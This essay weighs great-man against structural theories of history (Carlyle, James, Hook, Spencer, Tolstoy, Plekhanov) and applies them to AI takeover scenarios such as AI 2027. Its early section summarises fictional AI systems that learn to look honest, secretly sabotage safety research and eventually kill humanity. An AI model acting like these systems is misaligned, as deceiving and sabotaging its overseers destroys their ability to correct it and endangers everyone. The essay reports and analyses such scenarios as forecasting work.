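# Great individuals or social forces: theories of history and AI takeover scenarios

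## The dispute over individuals and social forces, and what an AI takeover scenario is

Theories of history differ over how much the course of events depends on the particular people involved. Historians ask whether the outcome would have been the same if a different person had been ruler or general, for instance whether France would have invaded Russia in 1812 under an emperor other than Napoleon. The same question applies to the company heads, presidents and officials in stories about how artificial intelligence (AI) could take power from humans, although the writers seldom raise it openly.

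Great-man theory is the view that exceptional individuals, by their personal qualities, are the main causes of historical change. The Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle gave the classic statement of it in his *Lectures on Heroes*, which began on 5 May 1840. He told his audience that world history "is at bottom the History of the Great Men who have worked here". His heroes included Muhammad, Shakespeare, Luther and Napoleon. The American philosopher William James defended a version of the theory in an 1880 lecture, and Sidney Hook defended a more limited one in *The Hero in History* (1943).

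The English philosopher Herbert Spencer thought Carlyle had cause and effect backwards. In *The Study of Sociology*, Spencer (1873) attacked the great-man theory by name and argued that a leader is a product of his society: "Before he can remake his society, his society must make him." In the 1860s, Leo Tolstoy had already mocked the supposed power of great commanders in *War and Peace*. Writers in this tradition look for structural explanations, which attribute events to economic, political, military or technological conditions that hold no matter who is in charge.

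Other writers emphasize chance. Blaise Pascal remarked in the seventeenth century that if Cleopatra's nose had been shorter, the face of the world would have changed. The historian J. B. Bury came to a similar position late in life. Bury (1902) had argued in his inaugural lecture at Cambridge, *The Science of History*, that history is a science. During and after the First World War he came to doubt that historians could establish causes at all, and his last writings stressed contingency. Contingency is the sensitivity of an outcome to small changes in earlier conditions. Its opposite is robustness, which means that the outcome would have come about anyway, by one path or another.

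### Two questions inside the dispute

If a city bus reaches the railway station ten minutes late, a structural explanation is that there were roadworks on the route and the timetable left no time for them, which would have delayed any driver. Testing that explanation requires a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened had something been different, such as "With another driver, the bus would still have been ten minutes late." Replaceability is the degree to which another person in the same position would have done the same thing. For the purpose of explaining the delay, this driver is almost perfectly replaceable.

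The same driver may be much less replaceable with respect to another outcome. Suppose a passenger came running across the road as the doors were closing, and the driver waited. Some drivers would have pulled away, so the passenger's morning did depend on who was driving. A claim about replaceability therefore means little unless it specifies the outcome and how finely that outcome is described. Many different decisions by many different people could have led to a coarsely described outcome, such as "a general European war in the 1910s." If the outcome is described more finely, as "a general European war that began in the first week of August 1914," a single delayed telegram might have prevented it. Two historians can seem to disagree about the power of individuals when one has the coarse outcome in mind and the other the fine one.

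The dispute among Carlyle, Spencer and Bury involves two questions that can be answered separately. The first is how sensitive the outcome was to small changes in what came before. The second is whether individuals were among the things it was sensitive to. Suppose that a water main burst on the bus route a minute before the bus came through, and that this alone caused the delay. The outcome was highly sensitive to small changes, because a slightly earlier bus would have got past. But it was not sensitive to who was driving, because a different driver who kept to the same timetable would have sat in the same queue.

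Great-man theory requires a yes to both questions, and it also requires that the difference come from the person's qualities. A king's death from a fever at a bad moment may change the course of a war, but his courage and intelligence did not change it. A structural explanation, if it succeeds, implies a no to the question about sensitivity, because the outcome would have been much the same under the kinds of change people usually have in mind, including a change of leader. Those who stress contingency answer yes on sensitivity but settle the question about persons case by case, because the small thing that made the difference may have been a decision, an illness or the weather. Evidence that an outcome was a close call therefore counts against Spencer but not in favour of Carlyle, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating every close call as proof of individual power.

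The distinction affects how people might try to bring about a better outcome. If the outcome depends on who holds a post, getting the right person into it is worth a great deal of effort. If it depends on conditions, replacing that person achieves little while those conditions last, and the effort should go into changing laws, incentives or the balance of power. If it depends on accident, neither approach gives much assurance, and the case is stronger for keeping reserves and avoiding irreversible steps.

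### What an AI takeover scenario is

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against human wishes. A scenario is a detailed, dated story of how the future might go, written to forecast, warn or recommend. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a prominent AI takeover scenario that follows a fictional company and two governments almost month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the team's material as a story. According to Rodriguez and Cox, millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance.

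A takeover of this kind can happen without looking like a coup. In *AI 2027*, managers and officials give the dangerous systems more authority because they are useful, without the systems having to break out of their data centres. By the time the systems turn on people, nobody can stop them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a commentary on recent forecasts, separates a visible takeover, in which AI systems are clearly in charge, from the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. The two can be far apart. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, humans probably lose their last plausible chance of control after December 2027, but the AI kills them only in mid-2030. The point of no return is more important for a theory of history because, by definition, which human holds which post no longer matters after it. Any dispute about individuals and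 social forces therefore has to concern the period before it.

These stories depend on superintelligence, meaning AI that is much better than the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. Mowshowitz describes it as AI that can do approximately everything better than you can. Scenario writers usually expect it to come from recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI systems do research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research faster. The summary of AI 2027 describes this loop using a multiplier for the speed of research. AI that writes code better than any human brings the multiplier to 4, which means that algorithms improve four times as fast as they would without AI help. A superhuman AI researcher brings it to 25, and superintelligence to 2,000, all within 2027. A loop this fast would leave institutions very little time to react, and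 many consequential decisions would fall within a few months.

Superintelligence is alarming partly because its developers may not be able to choose its goals. An AI system is misaligned when its goals differ from those its developers intended. In *AI 2027*, misalignment starts with training. Developers write down the principles a model should follow, then reward behaviour that appears to follow them. A model that has learned to look honest to its examiners can therefore earn the same reward as an honest one. At one stage of the story, the company's model fabricates data less often as training goes on, and the researchers cannot tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. Kokotajlo and colleagues distinguish this ordinary unreliability from what they call adversarial misalignment, where a system systematically plots to gain power over the humans who run it.

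In these stories, a superintelligence can be dangerous even if developers succeed in making it obedient, because whoever gives it orders could use it to seize power and then keep it without the support of the public, the courts or former allies. That would be a takeover by humans using AI, so it falls outside the definition of an AI takeover. But it raises the question about individuals especially sharply, since a very small group would be giving the orders.

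Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote their scenario as a story, with dates and votes in it, and say they aimed for predictive accuracy. They call the task impossible, like predicting how a third world war would go, but still worth attempting, because filling in the whole picture brings up connections that a vaguer forecast would miss, and concrete predictions let readers check later who was right. They started from the present, asked what would happen next, wrote that period, and repeated this until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and began again, many times. About 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies or AIs through an imagined crisis, informed the result, as did comments from more than 100 people. They wrote the more hopeful ending afterwards, from roughly the same premises, and warn that it is not a recommendation. Such a method forces its users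 to take sides in the dispute between Carlyle and Spencer, because each time they ask what happens next, they have to decide what a president or a chief executive does, and whether it would matter if he or she did something else.

In July 2026 the same team published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a story about what ought to happen, in which the United States and China strike a verified deal and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted Thomas Larsen, another team member, as wanting to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of stories from a European think tank, charts its scenarios on two axes, how fast AI progresses and how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. In one of them, "The Plateau", progress stalls for lack of data while Europe gains ground with smaller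 and cheaper models. Both axes describe conditions rather than people, so the layout leans towards structural explanation in a way that a single dated story does not.

### AI 2027 in outline

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, uses AI to automate its own research. Early in 2027 China steals one of its models, and the Chinese project, DeepCent, follows a few months behind. By September OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned and is secretly sabotaging safety research. In October a whistleblower alerts the press, and the company and the government form a joint Oversight Committee, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4. This decision is the branch point, where a scenario splits into different endings. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4's successors gain control and kill nearly everyone in 2030. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes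 6–4 to slow down. Researchers then build a superintelligence that obeys the committee, and the committee uses its power largely for good.

The authors thought 2027 was the most likely year for human-level general AI to arrive, though their median estimates were somewhat later. For a time, events seemed to lag behind the scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by July they had revised the figure to about 75%.

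*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. This means a system that a company would rather have than the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Mowshowitz puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thinks some people now treat a possibility as the baseline. Lifland and colleagues' forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. They consider a pause urgent, so the assumption does not mean they think one is impossible. A forecast of technical progress cannot establish whether the people now in charge could bring about a pause, or whether others in their place would try.

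## The case that individuals change history: Carlyle, James and Hook

Carlyle's lectures combine great-man theory, a causal claim, with the moral claim that everyone else ought to seek out great men and obey them. The two claims are easy to confuse. William James and Sidney Hook, the most careful later defenders of the causal claim, did not adopt the moral one.

### Carlyle's hero

Carlyle thought that sincerity makes a hero, and he meant more by this than honesty. A hero sees the facts for himself while his contemporaries rely on hearsay and custom, and he cannot help acting on what he sees. Muhammad told the Meccans that their idols were pieces of wood, and Luther told the Pope that an indulgence was paper with ink on it. Heroes did not need to hold office. Carlyle's list runs from Odin, whom he believed to have been a real man, to Robert Burns, who earned his living collecting excise taxes.

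Carlyle thought the followers a hero needs are already half prepared for him. In his view, a great thinker puts into words what other people were close to saying, so they recognize it as soon as they hear it. He also thought this kind of recognition holds societies together. He compared ranks and titles to banknotes, with real ability as the gold that makes them sound. A society can tolerate some forged notes, he argued, but when most are forged, a revolution follows.

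But if people were already so close to the thought, somebody else might have said it. Carlyle knew this objection from critics who called Luther a creature of his time. He answered by comparing the times to dry fuel and the great man to lightning. The fuel has to be there, but it does not light itself. He said that in some ages people had called loudly for a great man and gone to ruin because none came. This answer is reasonable in principle, since a condition can be necessary without being sufficient. But Carlyle did not name these ages, and a historian can say of any collapse that the right person failed to appear.

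Carlyle's evidence is less persuasive than his metaphors. Against the view that Muhammad was an impostor, he pointed out that 180 million people still lived by Muhammad's word after twelve centuries. He argued that a false man could not even build a brick house that stood, let alone found a religion. That may be a fair defence of Muhammad's character, but it does little to show what caused Islam to spread, because a faith that suited its converts' needs would also have lasted. Carlyle also looked only at successes, though many sincere prophets have died with few followers. He emphasised the crowds that mobbed the aged Voltaire in Paris, but they show only that even sceptical people admire someone, not that the person they admire changes events.

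Carlyle came closest to a real counterfactual when he discussed Luther's refusal to take back his writings before the Emperor at Worms in April 1521. He traced English Puritanism, the settlement of America and the French Revolution to that refusal, writing that "had Luther in that moment done other, it had all been otherwise". Soon afterwards, while defending Luther from blame for the wars of religion, he wrote that "the Reformation simply could not help coming". Both statements could be true if a break with Rome was coming anyway and Luther settled its date and character. But Carlyle did not say this. He credited Luther with the results he liked and blamed the wars on the state of the Church.

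Carlyle makes the moral claim most plainly in his last lecture. He told his audience that if a country found its ablest man, raised him to the highest place and revered him, no ballot box or constitution could improve on the result. He assumed that the ablest man would also be the most just. None of this follows from the causal claim. The New York Review of Books notes in an essay on Lenin that reputable historians have argued "no Hitler, no Holocaust". Anyone who accepts that argument believes Hitler had decisive influence, and so has good reason to want institutions that could have stopped him. Someone who believes in the power of individuals may therefore want tighter limits on rulers than someone who thinks rulers hardly matter.

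### James's argument from variation

In his 1880 lecture *Great Men and their Environment*, James gave the best-known answer to Spencer's objection that society makes the great man before he can remake it. James asked why communities change from one generation to the next, for example why Queen Anne's England was so different from Elizabeth's. He attributed the change to the accumulated influence of individuals, through their examples, initiatives and decisions.

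James began with how to choose among causes. If a boy kills a sparrow with a stone, the whole history of the universe in a sense led up to its death, and an all-knowing mind might cite the Milky Way as one of the causes. But people have limited minds and practical purposes, so they should look at the boy. If a man dines as one of thirteen and months later slips on his icy doorstep and dies, it helps the next visitor to put ash on the step, not to worry about the dinner. James thought Spencer was doing something like blaming the Milky Way when he explained a change by the whole "aggregate of conditions", because the explanation was so general that it could not be false and was useless.

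James took the main step in his argument from Darwin, who separated the question of why some giraffes are born with longer necks from the question of why those giraffes survive. Earlier writers on evolution had supposed that tall trees gave the giraffe its long neck by making it stretch. In Darwin's account, the trees explain why long-necked giraffes survive, while the differences at birth come from events in the egg and the embryo that have nothing to do with trees. James argued that unusual human ability also comes from physiological accidents, which is why the same parents in the same circumstances can have one brilliant child and one dull one. Society then adopts or rejects the unusual person.

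Such a person changes the community that adopts him, as the European rabbit changed New Zealand, and the community then responds differently to whoever comes next. James compared this to a young man who must choose by a certain day between business and the ministry. He takes the job in the counting-house, and after some years he can no longer become a minister. Nations commit themselves in the same way to a war or a religion, so one person's influence can outlast the person.

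James could therefore accept much of what Spencer said, including that not everyone suits every period. Peter the Hermit, who preached the First Crusade, would have ended up in an asylum in 1880, and Napoleon needed a revolution. Social conditions determine which gifted people become influential, but they do not produce those people, just as a publisher chooses which novels reach the shops but cannot publish one that nobody has written. James asked whether, if Shakespeare had died in infancy, another mother in Stratford would have had to bear a duplicate. But he also thought that individuals needed a receptive society: "The impulse dies away without the sympathy of the community."

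This gave James a more careful view of prediction than Carlyle's. He thought that conditions settle the broad outcome, while individuals settle its details. An observer could have foreseen that Italy and Germany would each become a stable unified state if somebody managed to start the process. But nobody could have foreseen that both would do it by submitting to one dominant state instead of forming a federation, because that depended on Cavour, Bismarck and Napoleon III all holding power at once.

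James's argument has a gap, because ability could arise independently of social need, as he claims, without being scarce. If a hundred people with roughly the right gifts are alive at any time, society will pick one of them, and the result may be much the same whichever it picks. Similarly, sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar shapes, because natural selection favours that shape in any animal that hunts by swimming fast. Whether a leader is replaceable depends on how many suitable people were available, and James's argument holds only if there were few.

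James's evidence on this point is thin. He noted that Sardinia had every material advantage over Sicily yet almost no notable history, while Sicily's had been brilliant. The writer he took the comparison from blamed foreign rule. James replied that foreign rule had lasted only because no Sardinian with enough patriotism and ability had been born to end it. He had no independent evidence that such people were missing, and inferred it from Sardinia's failure, which he was trying to explain.

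James also said little about upbringing. One of his examples of individual influence was John Stuart Mill, whom he credited with making English political and religious discussion more moderate. Mill's father started him on Greek at three and trained him to carry on the work of the reformer Jeremy Bentham. So a particular social circle had worked hard to produce the man whom English society later adopted, and the two sets of causes are less separate than James claimed. His point about duplicates still holds, however, because hardly any other child had an education like Mill's.

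### Hook's two kinds of influential person

James tended to treat all influential people alike, whether they owed their influence to genius or to what he called an "accidental position of authority". Hook (1943), in *The Hero in History*, made that difference central to his theory. Hook was an American philosopher who had studied Marx closely and rejected the idea that history has a fixed course. He returned to the question about Shakespeare and set it beside the opposite answer from Friedrich Engels, who held that someone else would have taken Napoleon's place if he had not existed.

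Hook called a person "eventful" if their actions changed the course of events, whether or not the person was remarkable. The Spectator's review of the book (1945) gave the example of Constantine, whose conversion to Christianity had enormous consequences, though he promoted the faith for imperial reasons and lacked the moral stature of a hero. He mattered because he was emperor. Hook's simplest illustration was the Dutch boy in the story who saves his town by putting his finger in a leaking dyke, though almost anybody in the town could have done the same.

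An "event-making" person also changes the course of events, and does so through exceptional intelligence, will or character. Hook wrote that such a person finds a fork in the road of history and also helps to create it. An eventful person arrives when two options are already open, while an event-making person pursues an option that seemed closed, or that nobody else had noticed, and makes it workable.

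Only examples of event-making people fully support great-man theory, because only these people change history through their personal qualities. Hook did not admire them the way Carlyle admired heroes. He devoted a chapter to whether a democracy can trust them and concluded that it must always be on its guard.

### Lenin in 1917

Hook's main test was the two Russian revolutions of 1917. In February, strikes, bread riots and a mutiny in the Petrograd garrison brought down the Tsar. Hook considered that revolution inevitable. Lenin, who was living in Zurich, had no part in it. In January he had told an audience of young socialists that his own generation might not live to see the decisive battles. Hook argued, however, that without Lenin the Bolsheviks would not have seized power in October, and that Lenin was therefore an event-making man.

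Much of the case rests on what the other Bolshevik leaders did while Lenin was away. In March, Kamenev and Stalin returned from Siberia, took over the party in Petrograd and offered the new Provisional Government conditional support. The socialist writer Ali says in *Tariq Ali asks why Lenin* that a large majority of the leadership was ready to compromise on many key issues before Lenin returned. Lenin arrived in April, on a train that the German government had allowed through its territory. He demanded that the party refuse all support to the Provisional Government and work to transfer power to the soviets, the elected councils of workers and soldiers. The party's Petrograd committee rejected his programme by thirteen votes to two, but he won the party over within weeks. In October he pressed the Central Committee into voting for an armed uprising, which Kamenev and Zinoviev opposed.

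People with very different politics have drawn the same conclusion. In *The greatest revolutionary*, an anti-communist essay for Lenin's centenary, Szamuely (1970) wrote that Lenin forced his fearful followers to take power. Trotsky, who organized the uprising, conceded in his history of the revolution that October would have been impossible without Lenin, which The New York Review of Books calls an "un-Marxist admission". The admission has some value as evidence because it went against Trotsky's own theory, but he also had a motive for making it. Stalin had by then driven him into exile, and a story in which the party went wrong until Lenin came back reflected badly on Stalin.

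The claim that no one else would have done what a leader did is usually a guess. There is stronger evidence for it in Lenin's case, because his most likely replacements had the chance to act without him. Kamenev and Stalin led the party for about three weeks and chose cooperation. Trotsky, the best candidate for a substitute, shared Lenin's aim, but he reached Petrograd only in May and joined the Bolsheviks only in the summer, after years of quarrelling with them. It is hard to see how he could have overruled Kamenev in a party he had just joined.

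Structural historians reply that the revolution had larger causes. In *Reform or Revolution*, Mattick attributed it to the population's war-weariness and the breakdown the war had caused. There is good evidence for this. The Bolsheviks won majorities in the Petrograd and Moscow soviets after General Kornilov's failed march on the capital in August, while Lenin was in hiding. He could not have seized power in a country that was feeding its cities and winning its war. Hook could accept all this. Conditions made it very likely that the Provisional Government would fall, but they did not make it likely that a single party would replace it by force in October. A coalition of socialist parties or a military dictatorship was also possible.

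So the argument holds for a fairly specific outcome, one-party Bolshevik rule beginning in the autumn of 1917. It is weaker for larger claims, such as Szamuely's view that the whole later course of world history would have been different without Lenin. That course depended on many further events, including the Bolsheviks' victory in the civil war, each with its own causes. Even the narrower outcome required luck, because if Berlin had refused the train, Lenin might have spent the crucial months writing letters from Switzerland.

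### The same case for technology and AI

This argument is harder to make about technology than about politics, because inventors usually have rivals working on the same problem. Technology and Society's essay *Do Individuals Matter in the Shape and Direction of Technological Change?* (2025) attempts it, relying heavily on Steve Jobs and Robert Oppenheimer. Jobs led the development of the Macintosh, the iPod and the iPhone without formal training in engineering, and the essay asks whether anyone can really think of him as a replaceable cog. He probably wasn't replaceable for the iPhone as people know it, but pocket computers that make calls and go online didn't depend on him, since several companies were selling them before the iPhone's release in 2007.

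The evidence about Oppenheimer comes from the physicist Isidor Rabi, who observed that other wartime laboratory directors were held in equal esteem, but only Oppenheimer became a public figure on the scale of Gandhi or Einstein. Like Carlyle's story about Voltaire, this is evidence of fame, and it does not show whether Los Alamos would have built the bomb later, or not at all, under one of the other directors.

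In 2026 The Economist asked, in a review of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Demis Hassabis, whether one person can direct a technology. Hassabis co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and now runs Google's AI research. He had unusual freedom to choose problems, and he shared a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on one of them, predicting the shapes of proteins. His choice seems to have influenced what AI was used for and when. He had much less control over the field as a whole. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google merged its two AI laboratories under Hassabis and put them to work on competing products.

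The founders of Mechanize, a startup that aims to automate work, have argued that physics and economic incentives determine the course of technology in advance. One reply is that influence is extremely unequal. A few people do most of the work in any group, a few scientists make most of the progress, and a few moments determine what happens for decades. According to this reply, a single decision at such a moment can lead to very different futures, and the development of advanced AI has many such moments.

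Some people have more influence than others, but this does not show that individuals are irreplaceable. An American president has far more influence than a postman, and most of it comes with the office. Measuring the person's own share requires comparing different people in the same post, as statistical studies of national leaders try to do. Some of the other evidence against Mechanize does not concern individuals. Printers in China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it had much less effect there because they needed thousands of characters, while European printers needed only a few dozen letters. The example shows that an invention's effects depend on its setting, which supports Spencer's view.

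Only the example of Stanislav Petrov concerns an individual. On 26 September 1983 Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty when the satellite warning system showed five American missiles approaching. He was supposed to report an attack to his superiors, but he correctly judged that the alarm was false and told them so. In the usual account, if he had followed the protocol, the Soviet Union would have launched its own missiles and destroyed much of civilization.

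The last step is the weak point, because Petrov could not launch anything himself. His report would have gone to senior commanders and then to the political leadership, who could have checked it against ground radar, which would have shown no missiles. They might also have wondered, as Petrov did, why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Their likely response is disputed, and some specialists in Soviet nuclear forces doubt that they would have launched.

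Defenders of the example can reply that Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide. Relations with Washington were very bad, and Soviet pilots had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. A confirmed warning from the duty officer would have made a mistaken launch more likely, even if still improbable. If it raised the chance from almost nothing to one in fifty, Petrov's decision was still among the most important of the century. This reply is sound, but it supports the weaker claim that Petrov removed a serious risk, since nobody can say with confidence that he prevented a war.

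Petrov also fits awkwardly into Hook's scheme. He was eventful in that he did nothing to create the fork, which came from a fault in a satellite system, and was at the desk because of a duty roster. Yet he was not like the boy at the dyke, because it is far from clear that anyone else on duty would have done the same. Petrov later said that his colleagues were all professional soldiers, trained to obey orders, and that he was the one with a civilian education. If he was right about them, his judgement made the difference, but only because the alarm went off during his shift.

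## The case that social forces decide: Spencer, Tolstoy, the Marxists and multiple discovery

Petrov credited his judgement to his civilian education, and so partly to his teachers. Herbert Spencer built a general argument against the great man theory of history on observations like this. Tolstoy, the Marxists and the sociologists of invention reached similar conclusions with different arguments, which need separate answers.

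### Where great men come from

In *The Study of Sociology*, Spencer challenged his opponents to explain where a great man comes from. If God sends him, history becomes a branch of theology. If he has a natural origin, then his society produced him along with its language, tools and manners, and earlier generations are the main cause of the changes he makes.

Spencer added that even if society had not produced the great man, he would be powerless without it. James Watt could not have built a steam engine among people who had no iron. Caesar inherited trained legions, and Helmuth von Moltke, whose Prussian armies had just beaten France, drew his soldiers from a nation of some forty million. Spencer conceded that in early societies, which spent much of their time fighting, a capable chief might be all-important. He thought Carlyle's admirers had assumed that what was once true would always be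 true.

But having causes does not make someone less of a cause. In a row of falling dominoes, the thirty-ninth knocks over the fortieth, and the fortieth still knocks over the forty-first. If only the earlier cause counted, present society would not count either, because earlier societies produced it.

A better argument, close to Spencer's, is that individual leaders may be replaceable. If a country's schools, army and churches turn out leaders of the same type year after year, removing one changes little, because the next will act in much the same way. Historians can check this case by case. For example, Sulla marched on Rome about forty years before Caesar did so in 49 BC, which suggests that more than one Roman commander was tempted to do this because soldiers looked to their commanders for land and pay. Spencer needed evidence like this, because his remarks about iron and legions show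 only that great men need materials to work with, which Carlyle never denied.

In *Aristocracy and Evolution*, the conservative writer W. H. Mallock criticized Spencer's method for lumping unequal people together as "man". Everybody in Watt's Britain inherited the same iron and lathes, but very few improved the steam engine. A follower of Spencer could reply that very few were needed, and point to Jonathan Hornblower, who patented a rival engine in 1781 that Watt's firm fought as an infringement.

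### Tolstoy and the battle of Borodino

Spencer traced events to earlier causes, whereas Tolstoy attributed them to everyone alive at the time. Historians had blamed the war of 1812 on Napoleon's refusal to withdraw his troops behind the Vistula and give back the duchy of Oldenburg. In Book Nine of *War and Peace*, Tolstoy answered that a French corporal's willingness to serve a second term was just as much a cause, because the war could not have happened if the corporal and a thousand others had refused.

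Later in the novel Tolstoy compared the historian's task to calculus. He started from Zeno's paradox, in which Achilles runs ten times as fast as a tortoise but seems never to catch it, because each time he reaches the place where it was, it has moved on by a tenth of the distance. Adding the steps together resolves the paradox. The sum 1 + 1/10 + 1/100 + ... is 10/9, so Achilles draws level after running 10/9 of the tortoise's head start. Tolstoy thought historians made Zeno's mistake when they split a continuous movement into separate events, or treated one king's will as equal to the sum of everybody's. He wanted them to take the smallest units, the inclinations of individual people, and learn to integrate them.

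Tolstoy never explained how to integrate individual wills. Integration works when small quantities simply add up, but an order from a general can change what fifty thousand people do on the same morning. The war also depended far more on Napoleon's will than on the corporal's. Napoleon could have called it off by changing his own mind, while the corporal could have stopped it only if thousands of others had refused with him, and a man who refused alone risked a firing squad.

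Tolstoy answered that Napoleon was not really free to change his mind. He called a king "history's slave" because the higher a man stands, the more people he is tied to and the less free he is. In the second epilogue, Tolstoy pictured an army as a cone. The soldiers at the base do the stabbing and burning and give no orders. Each rank above them is smaller, commands more and does less, up to the man at the top, who takes the least direct part. Tolstoy thought farms, businesses and government offices worked the same way. A ruler therefore depends on the people below him to get anything done.

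Tolstoy also explained why rulers look more powerful than he thought they were. They give thousands of orders, many of which nobody can carry out. Historians forget those orders and assume that the ones that matched what happened caused it. Napoleon, for example, spent years preparing to invade England and never landed there, but he did invade Russia, a country he had wanted as an ally.

Tolstoy's main example was the battle of Borodino, fought west of Moscow on 7 September 1812. He went through Napoleon's written plan and found that nobody carried out any of it. The plan placed 102 guns where their shells could not reach the Russians, so a commander on the spot had to move them forward. It sent Poniatowski's corps through a wood, where Russian troops blocked the way. Once the fighting began, Napoleon was too far away to follow it. By the time an officer reached him to report the capture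 of a bridge and ask for orders, the Russians had retaken it. Some historians blamed the disappointing result on Napoleon's cold, and Tolstoy replied that by their reasoning the valet who forgot the Emperor's waterproof boots was the saviour of Russia.

Tolstoy thought the French fought at Borodino because they were hungry and exhausted and wanted to reach Moscow. In a later chapter he wrote that they had seven hundred miles of hostile, starving country behind them and a few dozen miles ahead. He believed that if Napoleon had forbidden them to fight, they would have killed him and fought anyway.

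This explains well why a general could not steer a battle by messenger, but it works less well for orders that were easy to carry out. During the battle Napoleon's marshals asked him to send the Imperial Guard, nearly twenty thousand fresh troops, against the weakened Russian line. He refused, and the Russian army got away. Historians still disagree about whether the Guard could have destroyed it. But Napoleon made that decision, and it took effect at once because it required nobody to do anything. A commander could therefore hold back his reserves even if everything Tolstoy says about the cone is true.

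Tolstoy's own narrative contains similar cases. In Book Ten he denied that the Russians had planned to lure Napoleon inland. In his account, they retreated as they did partly because General Bagration disliked Barclay de Tolly, an unpopular foreigner, and avoided joining forces with him so as not to come under his command. Tolstoy told this story to ridicule the idea of a plan, but in it one general's dislike of another helped to shape the retreat, which is hard to describe as the working of a law.

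Isaiah Berlin saw this tension as the key to the whole novel. In *The Hedgehog and the Fox* (1953), he described Tolstoy as a writer with a genius for portraying particular people and moments who longed for a single law behind them and never found it. Berlin took Tolstoy's attack on great-man history seriously but found much less value in his alternative. He also noticed that Kutuzov, the Russian commander, was a sly old courtier in the early drafts and became a sage with a feeling for the nation's deepest needs. If commanders make no difference, such wisdom seems useless. Tolstoy might have replied that Kutuzov was wise enough to leave events alone. But the choice of commander could still have mattered, because several of Kutuzov's generals wanted to attack and one of them might have held his post.

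### Engels and Plekhanov on the substitute

Tolstoy believed that history had laws but could not name one. The Marxists thought they could, and they traced historical change to the way a society produces and exchanges what it needs. In *Engels to Borgius*, a letter of January 1894, Engels accepted that law, politics and religion also affect one another and the economy, so that events follow a zigzag course. But he argued that the longer the period and the wider the field, the more closely the overall trend runs parallel to economic development.

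Engels saw individuals as part of the chance variation in history. He thought it was pure chance that "this particular Corsican" became the military dictator of France, but that the Republic's exhausting wars had made some dictator necessary, and another man would have filled the place without Napoleon. Engels thought a substitute always turns up in the long run, though not always a good one, and mentioned Caesar, Augustus and Cromwell. He applied the same rule to his friend Marx, arguing that French historians had been working towards Marx's theory of history and that the American anthropologist Lewis Henry Morgan had reached it on his own.

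The Russian Marxist Georgi Plekhanov worked out the argument in detail in *On the Role of the Individual in History* (1898), and allowed individuals more influence than Engels had. France did badly in the Seven Years' War partly because the Prince de Soubise was an incompetent general, and Soubise kept his command because Louis XV's mistress, Madame de Pompadour, protected him. Plekhanov accepted that French society had not formed Louis's character, and that France might have lost fewer colonies under a different king. But he argued that Louis's weakness for women would have had no historical importance in the king's cook. This improves on Spencer's argument, because a society can determine how much a ruler's character matters without having formed it.

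Plekhanov then imagined leaders of the French Revolution dying early. If a falling brick had killed Robespierre in January 1793, he argued, somebody else would have taken his place, and his party might have fallen a few months earlier or later than it did. If a bullet had killed Napoleon at Arcole in 1796, other generals would have won the Republic's wars, though less brilliantly. The middle classes wanted order, and the politician Sieyès was looking for what he called a "good sword" to restore it. Plekhanov says Sieyès first thought of Jourdan, who died at the battle of Novi (he means Joubert; Jourdan lived until 1833), and then of Moreau, Macdonald and Bernadotte. If the man chosen had been more peaceful than Napoleon, the old royal family might never have returned, and Louis-Philippe might have become king in 1820 rather than 1830. Plekhanov thought such differences would have changed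 the features of events but not their general trend.

He thought people overrate Napoleon because of an optical illusion. Once Napoleon held the post, nobody else could hold it, so the others never had the chance to show their ability. In 1789 Ney, Murat and Soult were non-commissioned officers, Lannes was a dyer and Augereau was a fencing master. If the monarchy had lasted, nobody would have guessed that they could command armies. This is useful evidence against James, whose argument requires great ability to be scarce. Such ability was common enough in France, but a man without noble birth could seldom rise to a high command.

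Sidney Hook, who translated Engels's letter into English, later asked how anyone could know that the substitute would have come. Engels's evidence was that whenever a man was necessary, someone had always been found. But if the only sign that a man was necessary is that one appeared, no case could disprove the rule. Eighteenth-century Poland badly needed a ruler who could raise a proper army and overcome the veto that let a single deputy block parliament's work. Reform came too late, and Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the country among themselves. Engels could reply that conditions in Poland did not allow for such a ruler, but then he would be calling a leader necessary only where one had succeeded.

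Plekhanov has a better answer than Engels, at least for France. Sieyès was looking for a general before Napoleon came back from Egypt, so there is evidence of an opening for one apart from the fact that Napoleon filled it. But there were fewer candidates than Plekhanov supposed. By most accounts Moreau did not want the role, and Bernadotte declined to join the coup. It seems likely that some soldier would have ruled France by the early 1800s without Napoleon, but much less likely that he would have marched to Moscow.

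That leaves the question of what counts as a mere feature. If a more peaceful general had taken power, hundreds of thousands of men would not have died in Russia. Plekhanov could call these deaths a detail of the rise of the middle class, but a theory that does so leaves out most of what people want to know when they ask whether Napoleon mattered. Plekhanov also wrote that no great man can force on a society relations for which its economy is not yet ready. In 1917 he judged that Russia was not ready for socialism and opposed Lenin's seizure of power, but Lenin's party went on to rule for more than seventy years.

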